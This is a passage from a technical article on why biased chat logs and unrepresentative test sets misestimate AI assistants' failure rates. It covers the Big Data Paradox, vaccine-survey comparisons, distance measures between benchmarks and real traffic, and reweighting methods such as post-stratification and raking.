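Grading more of the log doesn't remove the half-point error. If the developer grades a random tenth of it, f drops from 50% to 5%, but ρ also drops, and the error is still half a point on average. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong rate, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 400 graded conversations, a typical 95% interval would run from about 0.3% to 2.7% and include the true rate. With 10,000, it would run from 1.26% to 1.74%,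 and with a million, from 1.47% to 1.52%. Both of these narrower intervals miss the true rate.

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, demonstrated the paradox on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated every response from a language model, so the true averages are known. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others. With 5% of the responses sampled, the correlation was only 0.029 in size. As the samples grew, the bias persisted and fewer of the 95% intervals contained the true average. Because the researchers created the selection bias themselves, the experiment doesn't show how biased actual chat logs are.

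For rare failures, even a correlation of 0.05 is large. In the example, it means the log contains 75% of failed conversations and just under 50% of the others. Meng shows that f and the failure rate together limit how large ρ can be. With half of the conversations recorded and a 1% failure rate, the maximum is about 0.10, reached only when every failure is in the log. A developer will probably find it easier to judge what share of failed and successful conversations reach the log than to judge ρ directly.

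The log may well contain more than half of all conversations. The developers covered by *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of privacy policies, all train on users' chats by default, and most require people who object to opt out. If the log contains 90% of conversations and 1% of all conversations fail, it can't show a failure rate above 1.11%, even if it contains every failure. But it could also show a rate of zero, because all the failures could be in the missing 10%. High coverage therefore limits how much a log can exaggerate the rate of a rare failure, but the log can still miss the failure entirely. Missing it may be the greater worry, because Zou found that people with more sensitive tasks take more privacy measures.

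### Two large vaccine surveys and a small one

In spring 2021, three online surveys asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared the surveys with the count. The three were a survey of Facebook users by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, and a small poll by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos.

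| Survey | Typical sample | Share of invited people who took part | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 | Effective sample size at that error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points | about 8 |
| Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points | about 12 |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4.2 points | about 130 |

The last column is σ² divided by the squared error. It uses a true vaccination rate of about 62%, the mid-May figure in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024). Bradley and colleagues' calculations agree for the large surveys, putting Delphi-Facebook's effective sample size below 10 in April and Household Pulse's reduction in effective sample size at more than 99% by May. Axios-Ipsos was much less accurate than usual in mid-May. Its median effective sample size between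 February and May was 859, according to Yang and colleagues. Its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Errors in the CDC's count can't explain the gap. Bradley and colleagues considered errors of up to 10% of the reported figure, or about six percentage points when that figure is 62%.

Both large surveys weighted their answers. Delphi-Facebook weighted by age and gender but not education, and people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample, compared with 39% of American adults. Better weights might have helped, but Household Pulse weighted by education, race, age, sex and state and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten percentage points in late May.

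Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one March wave of the Axios-Ipsos poll by age and gender alone, to roughly copy Delphi-Facebook's method. The poll then overestimated vaccination by 2 points, one more than before, while Delphi-Facebook was 11 points too high at about the same time, so most of the difference must come from something other than the weighting. Axios-Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses and gives tablets and internet access to people who have none. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the large surveys also reached too few rural people and had the wrong balance of political views, but neither survey included a question about party.

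Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized surveys against the CDC's figure, and two missed it. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark vaccination rate and found a median error of 9.8 points. The errors in 29 of the surveys were larger than chance would explain.

### What biased data can still measure

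In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) replied on behalf of the team that runs the Delphi-Facebook survey. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but said its purpose was to detect sudden changes and compare places, which required a large sample. By early May, its ranking of the states had a correlation of 0.8 with the CDC's. A random sample of 10 or 20 people couldn't rank 50 states. In their simulations, matching the survey's ranking would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000 people in late March, when the ranking was close to its worst, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

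They also argued that ρ can rise without any change in who responds. Suppose half of the population is keen on vaccines and 2% of them respond to the survey, while only 0.5% of the other half respond. Four-fifths of the respondents then come from the keen half. When 20% of the keen half and 10% of the other half are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When those vaccination rates reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%. The error quadruples from 3 to 12 percentage points and ρ rises too, even though response rates stay the same.

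This model supports using the survey to spot trends, but it also supports Bradley and colleagues' criticism that the large surveys overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. In the model, the survey overestimates every increase by a fifth. In Yang and colleagues' data for February to mid-May, the survey's estimate rose by about 56 percentage points and the CDC's by about 46, also an overestimate of about a fifth.

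Yang and colleagues tested the defence by calculating a separate effective sample size for each question. For the overall US vaccination rate the median was 15, but for the change from one week to the next it was 10,113, because an error that barely changes between weeks almost cancels out when one week's figure is subtracted from the next. For the gap between women and men it was about 2,000, though the survey put the gap at 5 points when it was 7. In India, where the weekly sample was about 25,000, the effective size was 2 for the overall rate and about 1,900 for the weekly change. The errors in the US weekly change were typically only 0.7 points, but they were mostly in the same direction, so they added up to about ten points over three months.

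An AI developer can rely on the same defence when asking whether an update has made failures more common. Suppose the failure rate of the assistant with the 50% log doubles from 1% to 2%, and failed and successful conversations remain as likely as before to reach the log. The failure rate in the log then rises from 1.5% to 3.0%. The developer correctly sees that the rate has doubled, but overestimates the increase at 1.5 percentage points instead of 1. But if many users opt out in the week of the update, the log may show a change that has nothing to do with the assistant.

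The defence also applies, with less certainty, to comparisons of several models on the same logged prompts. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models respond to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publish their chats. They then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT's own traffic. The estimated rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average. Within each type of failure, the estimated and true rankings of the models had an average correlation of 0.57, so the comparisons were somewhat informative but far from reliable. Consent is only one possible reason for the differences, since the WildChat data were also two to three years old.

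Comparisons between models are less reliable when users choose which model to use. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that the traits that lead people to pick a model can also affect how they judge its answers. If programmers prefer one model and give it harder tasks, its log can contain more failures even if it is better at programming. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a small experiment that assigns models at random.

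No version of the defence applies to the claim that an assistant fails in fewer than 1% of conversations, or to an estimate of how many people it harms. Both are claims about levels, and for estimating a level, the vaccine survey's 250,000 responses were about as accurate as a random sample of ten.

### The need for a trusted benchmark

Nobody can calculate ρ from the data alone, because every unit in the data has r = 1. If they could, the identity would give them the true answer. Meng could calculate ρ only after the votes were counted, and Bradley and colleagues needed the CDC's count, but no public body counts chatbot failures.

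Even with a benchmark, ρ is hard to interpret, because calculating it from the total error counts false answers as selection bias. Reinhart and Tibshirani give the example of an interviewer so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated ρ would be large even if the sample were random. They add that Axios-Ipsos worded its question differently, which may account for part of its advantage. An AI developer who compared automatically graded logs with a hand-graded benchmark would have the same trouble telling a biased log from a faulty grader.

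Past data can sometimes replace a current benchmark. Chooi used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 survey, which cut the typical error in estimates of Trump's state vote shares from 13 points to 5. This worked because the correlations were similar in the two elections, and Chooi warns that they may differ in the next one. A chatbot's users and privacy settings can change greatly in far less than eight years.

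A developer who can score a random sample of all conversations, including those outside the log, can use it as a benchmark for the log. The sample alone is enough to estimate the failure rate for that month, but the ρ found by comparing the two may help to correct the log in later months. That ρ is little guide to other types of failure, because a log can be biased for one type and not for another.

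Without such a sample, a developer can only assume a range for how much selection distorts the log and report the resulting range of failure rates. If failed conversations are k times as likely as others to be in the log, the odds of failure in the log are k times the true odds. Suppose the failure rate in the log is 1.5% and the developer can defend assuming that k is between one half and two. The true rate is then between about 0.76% and 2.96%, before allowing for sampling error. Grading ten million conversations instead of ten thousand would not narrow this range.

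## Measuring how far an evaluation is from actual use

Scoring real conversations takes time, but a developer with a trustworthy sample of them can compare what users ask with what the test asks before scoring anything. This comparison shows whether test and use differ. Whether the difference changes the failure rate is a separate matter, as subtracting R_Q from R_P makes clear:

R_P − R_Q = Σ (P(x) − Q(x)) · h(x)

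For the invented assistant, the sum is −0.40 × 1% + 0.20 × 3% + 0.20 × 8% = 1.80 percentage points, which is the full difference between 1.65% and 3.45%. If the assistant failed in 3% of conversations in every group, the group shares would differ by just as much, but the sum would be zero. A gap matters only along features related to failure. For example, a test panel with too many people born in March is unrepresentative but still usable, because birth month is unrelated to failure.

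### Comparing shares over fixed categories

The simplest way to measure the gap is to choose a set of categories in advance, assign every test item and every sampled conversation to a category by the same method, and compute each category's share of both sets. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(g) − Q(g)|

For the invented assistant it is (0.40 + 0.20 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40, meaning that 40% of the test conversations would have to change groups for the test to match actual use. Without the factor of one half, the formula would count each of these conversations twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortage in another. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. (It can also limit how wrong a failure rate is, as a later section on risk bounds explains.)

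*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) measured the distance between actual use and SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which AI agents resolve reported issues in existing software projects. The researchers pooled 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench and compared them with 14,603 coding requests that people sent to coding agents in June and July 2026. An AI model sorted the tasks and requests by six sets of categories.

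| What the categories describe | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Task type, broad | 0.72 |
| Task type, detailed | 0.79 |
| Usage scenario | 0.57 |
| Technical domain, broad | 0.23 |
| Technical domain, detailed | 0.53 |
| User's role | 0.25 |

The two rows for technical domain show how coarse categories hide a gap. Merging categories can never increase the distance, because any surplus in one category offsets any shortage in another. If the developer of the invented assistant recorded only whether a user belonged to group C, the distance would drop from 0.40 to 0.20. For SWE-bench, the detailed categories show that debugging makes up 62.2% of the benchmark but only 14.2% of the coding requests.

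Missing labels can increase the measured distance. Nearly half of the coding requests had no task-type label, and the published distances include "unlabelled" as a category, which contains no SWE-bench tasks. Programming makes up all of SWE-bench and 53.1% of the labelled requests, so the distance for broad task types is 0.47 when unlabelled requests are excluded, compared with 0.72 when they are included. The mismatch is still large among labelled requests, since bug fixing accounts for 67.4% of SWE-bench but 13.8% of those requests.

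Shi and colleagues also built their own benchmark from the requests. They first selected 300 requests whose category shares closely matched the traffic, with a distance of at most 0.023 in each of the six sets of categories. But matching each set separately does not guarantee that the combinations match. For example, a test can contain the right share of students and the right share of database tasks but no students who need help with a database. They then cut the 300 requests to 129, dropping trivial edits and requests that only involved setting something up. They tried to preserve the category shares, but a benchmark without the easy requests is probably harder than actual use even if every share is right.

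Finer categories reveal more, but they also make small samples look further away than they are. If traffic is spread evenly over 100 topics and someone draws 100 conversations at random, about 37 topics will get no conversation, so the sample will be at a distance of about 0.37 from the traffic it came from.

The remedy is to measure how much distance chance alone produces. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, did this for a chatbot that answers students' questions at Warsaw University of Technology. They compared 1,851 questions that an AI tool generated from the faculty's documents with 322 questions that 89 students said they had recently needed answered. They measured the distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no overlap. On this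 scale, the invented assistant would score 0.13. The generated and real questions were 0.203 bits apart. Random subsets of 165 generated questions were about 0.016 bits from the full generated set, so the small number of real questions can't explain the gap.

### Training a classifier to tell test from traffic

A developer who doesn't know which categories to choose can use a classifier to look for differences. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes the procedure. The developer labels equal numbers of test items and real conversations by source, shuffles them, and sets some aside. The developer then trains a classifier on the rest to predict the labels and measures its accuracy on the items set aside. If the test items and real conversations come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

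If the classifier for the invented assistant receives only each user's group, the most accurate rule is to label group A as "test" and groups B and C as "traffic". This rule correctly labels 80% of the test items and 60% of the traffic, or 70% overall when the two sources contribute equal numbers of items. In general, the best possible accuracy on such a balanced set is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance. An accuracy of 70% on a large set of new items shows that this distance is at least 0.40.

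Chance can push the accuracy above 50%, especially when few items are set aside. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) shows that when there is no real difference, the accuracy approximately follows a normal curve around 50% with a standard error of 1/(2√n), where n is the number of items set aside. With 1,000 items, an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the threshold is 58.2%. The same paper calls the test unsuitable for small data sets, because the items used for training can't also count towards the result. If the two sources supply unequal numbers of items, the developer should average the accuracy on test items and the accuracy on traffic. Otherwise, a classifier that labels every item "traffic" would score 90% on a pool that is nine-tenths traffic.

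An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that test and traffic match. The review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) notes that the method's power to detect a difference depends heavily on the classifier, and a weak one may miss it. Even the best possible classifier has trouble detecting a difference that involves only rare kinds of input. If 1% of traffic consists of requests that never occur in the test, and everything else matches, the highest achievable accuracy is 50.5%. The developer would have to set aside about 27,000 items for an even chance of detecting the difference. Yet if the system fails on all of these requests, they add a percentage point to the failure rate.

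A classifier can also reach high accuracy by using differences that don't matter for the question being studied. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives an example from research on whether language models memorise their training data. WikiMIA, a data set for this research, contains two sets of texts from different periods. A classifier that never queried a language model told them apart with a balanced accuracy of about 0.855, using only topic and vocabulary. On training and validation texts from the Pile, another collection, the same method scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which is about chance. A classifier could likewise separate test prompts from the prompts in an AI system's traffic because the test's writers use full stops and the system's users don't.

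A quick way to check whether the gap matters is to see whether the system fails more often on the test items that the classifier mistakes for traffic than on the rest. In the invented example, the classifier labels the 2,000 test conversations from groups B and C as "traffic", and the assistant fails in 85 of them, or 4.25%, compared with 1% of the others. The features that separate test from traffic are therefore related to failure, so the gap matters. (The next section explains how to turn the classifier's scores into weights that correct for it.) If the two rates were equal, the gap might be harmless, but this check can't detect failures on kinds of input that the test lacks altogether.

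### Distances between text embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To compare a test with traffic, the developer embeds both sets and measures how far apart the two clouds of vectors are. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the clouds onto many lines and averages how far points must move along each line for one cloud to match the other. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, uses average similarities:

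MMD² = similarity within the test + similarity within traffic − 2 × similarity between test and traffic

Kaur applied such measures to AdvBench, HarmBench (a similar set of harmful requests), and 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With a neural embedding model, prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.19 to one another but 0.055 to the users' queries. With TF-IDF, an older method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, the figures were 0.18 and 0.057.

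Any narrow collection would show part of this contrast. Two ordinary queries, such as one about a recipe and one about a spreadsheet, also have little in common, so a similarity of 0.055 may not be unusually low. MMD is better evidence because it includes the similarity within traffic. Kaur found a separation with both MMD and sliced Wasserstein distance.

The size of the separation is harder to judge. The distances between the two benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, about the same as their distances from ordinary traffic (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur concludes that the benchmarks sample a narrow and partly redundant region and that actual use does not lie between them. The distances don't support "redundant" very well, since redundant benchmarks should be closer to each other than to ordinary traffic.

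Kaur stresses that these distances are measured only from ordinary traffic, and that the benchmarks may be much closer to real attacks. Nobody can check this with public data because, as far as Kaur knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks, and recommends reporting a separate distance to each component of actual use, including deliberate attacks.

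Embedding distance can also miss differences that cause a system to fail. Two questions about the maximum dose of a painkiller will have nearly the same embedding even if only one mentions liver disease, and that detail may determine whether an answer is dangerous. A small distance between the evaluation and actual use can therefore be falsely reassuring. A large distance may reflect only a change of topic, which doesn't matter if the system handles both topics equally well.

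### A gap that topics did not explain

For the Warsaw chatbot, the gap between generated questions and students' questions did change the result. Kucia and Gawlik tested three ways for the chatbot to search the faculty's documents and counted how often the right page appeared among the first five results. The success rates were 82% to 90% for the generated questions and 53% to 55% for the students' questions. The student rates cover only the 165 questions that a single page could answer. The rest were ambiguous, or needed personal details or live information.

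The success rate fell within six of the seven largest topics that appeared in both sets, so the difference in topics was not the main problem. The students' questions were also much shorter, averaging 6.8 words against 15.7 for the generated ones, and a student might write just "Timetable?". A developer who had matched the topics perfectly would still have expected far too high a success rate. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that the students may have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, so the drop in actual use could be smaller.

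The generated questions also favoured a slower system. The best search method on them combined matching by meaning with matching by keywords and succeeded in 89.6% of cases, compared with 84.9% for matching by meaning alone in the same database. On the students' questions, the combined method scored 52.7% and matching by meaning alone scored 54.5%. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but the difference is three questions out of 165, so it is safer to conclude that the combined method lost its advantage. It still took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. None of the methods looks impressive, since returning the five most requested pages for every question would also have scored 54.5%.

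### Model rankings in different groups of users

HUMAINE, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), is the largest study of how users' demographics affect the ranking of AI models. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and chatted with two anonymous models for at least three turns, sending every message to both. They then picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers divided participants into 22 groups by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. They used a single statistical model to estimate each AI model's general strength and how much each group's preferences departed from it.

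Petrova and colleagues measured the disagreement by averaging how many places a model's rank in each group differed, in either direction, from its overall rank. Ranks shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political affiliations and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and did better with older participants.

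By this evidence, a panel with too few older people would distort a ranking more than one with the wrong balance of political views. This matters for online panels, which, like Zou's, may include few older people. But random error also moves ranks, especially among the many lower-ranked models that the study could not tell apart, so some of the 2.8 places would probably appear even if all ages had the same preferences. The contrast between age and the other two traits is more convincing than the 2.8 figure, because the strata had similar numbers of comparisons, so random error should have affected all three traits similarly.

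All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants and sells recruitment as a service, including by demographic group. The company therefore benefits from the conclusion that demographics matter. It has published the data, so others can check the analysis.

HUMAINE measured preferences rather than failures and reveals little about safety. When participants compared models on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, against 10% when they compared them overall. The researchers suggest that conversations on freely chosen topics rarely bring out differences between models in these areas. A developer therefore can't assume that age also matters most for harmful answers.

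A model's performance can also depend on the language people use. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided the votes on LMArena, a public ranking site, into four groups by prompt language. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on average but did markedly worse for some languages. To get the best guaranteed result for every language group, they had to spread users across four models.

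They also give an invented example of how a small change in the user mix can change which model wins. English speakers prefer model 1 to model 3 in 80% of comparisons, and Spanish speakers prefer it in 20%. If a share α of users speak English, model 1 wins 0.8α + 0.2(1 − α) of its comparisons with model 3, which is more than half only if α is more than half. Model 1 therefore wins with 51% English speakers and loses with 49%. When two models are this close, a total variation distance of 0.02 is enough to reverse the result, but if one model leads in every group, no change in the mix can reverse it.

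### The same questions in users' own accounts

Every distance described so far compares the text of test prompts with the text of real ones, so it would be zero if users sent exactly the test prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) studied this case in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They used Prolific to recruit 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. For comparison, the researchers ran what they call an offline evaluation, sending the same prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through a programming interface that keeps no memory of any user.

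Nine prompts asked the models to recommend things such as films, restaurants or companies, and the answers to all nine varied more between users' accounts than between offline runs. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of offline answers but in 35% of answers from users' accounts. The other four prompts came from MMLU, a benchmark that tests knowledge, and ETHICS, one that tests moral judgement. Across users' accounts, the models gave all four possible answers to one MMLU question.

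These results show that identical prompts can lead to different behaviour, but not how much a benchmark score would change. Wang and colleagues used only four benchmark questions, which they deliberately chose because the models already answered them inconsistently offline. Personalisation may not explain the whole difference either, because a chat product may also give the model instructions and tools that the programming interface does not.

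The researchers had the models answer 514 MMLU questions for ten simulated users, in some cases by adding a real person's past conversations before the question. Gemini 2.0 Flash consistently scored lower this way than in any offline run. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with an added history gave at least one answer that it had not given in ten offline runs. Ten more offline runs would also have produced some new answers, so part of the 23% is due to chance. The lower Gemini scores are stronger evidence because they are overall results and do not depend on how many rare answers appear in ten runs.

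The input x includes more than the user's message. If an evaluator defines x as the text alone, the failure rate for a given x can differ between test and use, and covariate shift does not hold. Adding past conversations and what the system remembers about the user to x helps, but it reduces the overlap between test and use, as adding variables usually does. For example, a test that starts every conversation from a blank account has no cases comparable to users with a long history.

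### Mismatch in question difficulty

Topics, embeddings and demographics may or may not be related to failure. Difficulty is related to it by definition, because researchers estimate it from how often models fail. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, did this for 25 popular benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty bᵢ, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

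1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Counting only how many models fail a question would ignore how capable those models are.

Sun and colleagues put the questions' difficulties on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared each benchmark with a target distribution using the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the average distance that questions would have to move along the scale to match the target. Unlike total variation, W accounts for how far apart the categories are, so a benchmark that replaces the target's very easy questions with slightly less easy ones has a much smaller W than one that replaces them with very hard ones.

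The distance W limits how much a benchmark can distort a comparison between two models. The gap between their scores on the benchmark differs from the gap on the target by at most L × W, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. ScienceQA, a set of science questions, had the largest distance, 0.178. If the gap between two models changes by at most 20 percentage points per unit of difficulty, ScienceQA distorts it by at most about 3.6 points. A model that leads by more than this on the target will also lead on ScienceQA.

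Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.10 from an even spread of difficulties, but they may still represent the difficulty of what users ask. Sun and colleagues prove that an even spread is the most cautious choice for someone who has no idea where on the difficulty scale two models differ. A developer with access to traffic does have some idea, and if most users ask easy questions, a benchmark with many easy questions may be closer to actual use than an evenly spread one.

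The researchers also looked for stretches of the scale with no questions. In eight benchmarks, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale. If a model gets better or worse only within a gap, the benchmark may not register the change, however often the evaluator repeats the questions. This failure of overlap affected even HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 questions, whose largest gap covered 16.5% of the scale.

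To compare a benchmark with real traffic in this way, a developer would have to collect and score several models' answers to a sample of users' requests. Once its own model's answers are scored, it can estimate the failure rate in use directly and see whether the gap matters. The difficulty estimates are still useful because they describe the requests, so the developer can reuse them for the next model without scoring everything again.

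## Reweighting an evaluation to match its users

If the test inputs differ from users' inputs only in their mix, the developer can correct the failure rate without running new tests. The developer weights each test result so that results from underrepresented users count more and those from overrepresented users count less.

### The importance-weighting identity

The failure rate in use is R_P = Σ P(x) · h(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing, provided Q(x) is not zero:

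R_P = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · h(x) = E_Q[w × loss]

Here w is the importance weight P(x)/Q(x), the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E_Q is the average over the evaluation distribution. Evaluators can calculate the right side from test results and weights alone, which gives them the left side, a
measure of actual use. In practice, they add up the weighted losses and usually divide by the sum of the weights rather than by the number of items, so that an error in the overall scale of the weights cancels out.

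The identity requires both overlap and covariate shift. Without overlap, users send some inputs for which Q(x) = 0, and reweighting cannot account for them. If the covariate shift assumption fails, the test measures an h(x) that differs from the one for users.

For the invented assistant, the calculation is short:

| Group | Share of use | Share of test | Weight | Failures in the test | Weighted failures |
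|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 80% | 0.5 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 35% | 15% | 2.33 | 45 | 105 |
| C | 25% | 5% | 5 | 40 | 200 |

After weighting, the 165 failures count as 345. The weights of all 10,000 conversations still add up to 10,000, so the estimated failure rate rises from 1.65% to 3.45%, the true rate in use.

Survey statisticians reweighted samples long before machine-learning researchers did. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), which presents a method for estimating a model's accuracy on new data, credits importance weighting to a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, who weighted each sampled unit by the inverse of its chance of selection. In 2000, Hidetoshi Shimodaira used the ratio P/Q to weight training data under covariate shift. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) draws on both traditions to validate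 environmental maps. For language models, *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) defines a deployment-weighted score with one weight for each group of questions, such as a difficulty level or subject. The paper's experiments test the estimates within groups but not the deployment-weighted score.

Weights can also convert between units. If a developer tests one conversation per user but wants the failure rate per conversation, a user who has 50 conversations should count 50 times as much as a user who has one. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates the difference with a bridge made of equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres long, but 80% of the distance across the bridge is on the long spans, so the average span length weighted by distance is 6.8 metres.

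### When the correction changes the verdict

*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), which evaluates language models that flag illicit transactions, is an extreme example of how much weighting can change a score. Only 0.12% of transactions in one of its full test sets are illicit, so the researchers made a smaller subset that keeps all of the illicit transactions and a fraction of the rest. When GPT-OSS-20B flagged a transaction in this subset, it was right 32.8% of the time. Weighting the results to match the full set lowers that figure to 0.118%, slightly worse than flagging transactions at random. Weighting also changed which model ranked first, but the new ranking means little because the leading models scored so close to a rule that flags every transaction.

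The researchers knew these weights because they had removed the transactions themselves. A developer who reweights to match actual users has to estimate the weights, and the effect is often milder. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) applied three sets of weights to the results of 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. One weighted all subjects equally, one weighted each by its number of questions, and one doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The choice of weights changed the models' scores but not their ranking. These weights were far more even than those for the invented assistant, where a conversation from group C counts ten times as much as one from group A.

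### Choosing a method

The main methods differ in what the developer has to know about actual use and in how much test data they need.

| Method | What the developer must know about actual use | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | The share of every combination of characteristics | There are few combinations, each with plenty of test items |
| Raking | The share of each characteristic separately | Nobody has published the shares of the combinations |
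| Calibration weighting | Shares or averages of chosen features | Numerical features, such as prompt length, matter too |
| Multilevel regression with post-stratification | The share of every combination | There are many combinations with few test items each |
| Density ratio from a classifier | A sample of individual inputs | The known categories don't capture the difference |

### Post-stratification and raking

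Post-stratification divides the population into cells, one for each combination of characteristics, and gives every test item in a cell the weight

w = share of the cell in actual use / share of the cell in the test

The calculation for the invented assistant was post-stratification with three cells. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They had a language model rewrite benchmark questions in the styles of invented people, then discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. The discards could have changed the mix of easy and hard questions, so they sorted the original questions into ten clusters by how well models answered them and weighted the remaining questions to match the original mix.

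The number of cells grows quickly as characteristics are added. Three user groups, two devices, 20 languages and ten topics make 1,200 cells, so a test of 10,000 conversations has an average of about eight per cell. Sarig and colleagues warn that people in very small cells can get very large weights, which makes the estimate noisier. Numerical characteristics such as age also have to be divided into bands.

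Raking needs only the separate shares of each characteristic. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant knows that 48% of actual conversations take place on a computer and 52% on a phone, but not how the devices divide within each group. Raking adjusts the test to match the groups, then the devices, then the groups again, until both match:

| Group and device | Conversations in the test | After matching groups | After matching devices |
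|---|---|---|---|
| A, computer | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| A, phone | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| B, computer | 900 | 2,100 | 1,680 |
| B, phone | 600 | 1,400 | 1,820 |
| C, computer | 180 | 900 | 720 |
| C, phone | 320 | 1,600 | 2,080 |

The first adjustment multiplies the groups by 0.5, 2.33 and 5. This leaves 60% of the weighted conversations on computers, so the second adjustment multiplies computer conversations by 0.8 and phone conversations by 1.3. The device shares now match, but the group shares have moved to 37%, 35% and 28%. Repeating both adjustments brings the group shares to 39.7%, 35.0% and 25.3%, and further rounds make the remaining error negligible.

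Raking fills in the unknown combinations by assuming that the characteristics are associated in the test as they are among users. In the test, the odds that a conversation takes place on a phone are 5.3 times as high in group C as in group A. Each adjustment multiplies the weights of all conversations in a group, or on a device, by the same number, so the ratio stays at 5.3 however many rounds the developer runs. If the developer recruited group C's testers through a phone app, the true ratio may be much lower. For this reason, Sarig and colleagues advise against using raked weights to study a subgroup if the shares of the combinations are available. A developer with complete logs can usually count the combinations, so raking is mainly useful for targets from outside sources, such as Pew's separate tables of AI use by age and by education.

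### Calibration weighting

Calibration weighting extends the idea to any feature the developer can measure. Let g(xᵢ) be the features of test item i and m their averages in actual use. The weights have to satisfy

Σ wᵢ · g(xᵢ) = m, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Usually, many sets of weights meet these conditions, so the software picks the most even set by some measure. Raking is the special case in which the features are categories and the measure is entropy.

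The questions generated for the Warsaw chatbot were much longer than the students' own. If the set contains enough short questions, calibration could give them more weight so that the weighted average length matches the students' average. The distribution of lengths could still differ, and a short generated question may still be clearer than a student's.

Brenning and Suesse used calibration to match a measure of difficulty. Predicting air pollution at a place from measurements at nearby stations gets harder as the distance to the nearest station grows. They weighted the validation results to match the whole map in both this distance and environmental conditions. In simulations, this nearly eliminated or substantially reduced the bias, provided the validation tasks covered the full range of conditions. When they mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany, ordinary validation overestimated the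 model's error, so reweighting can also make a system look better. For an AI developer, the equivalent of distance might be the number of turns in a conversation or the length of an attached document.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

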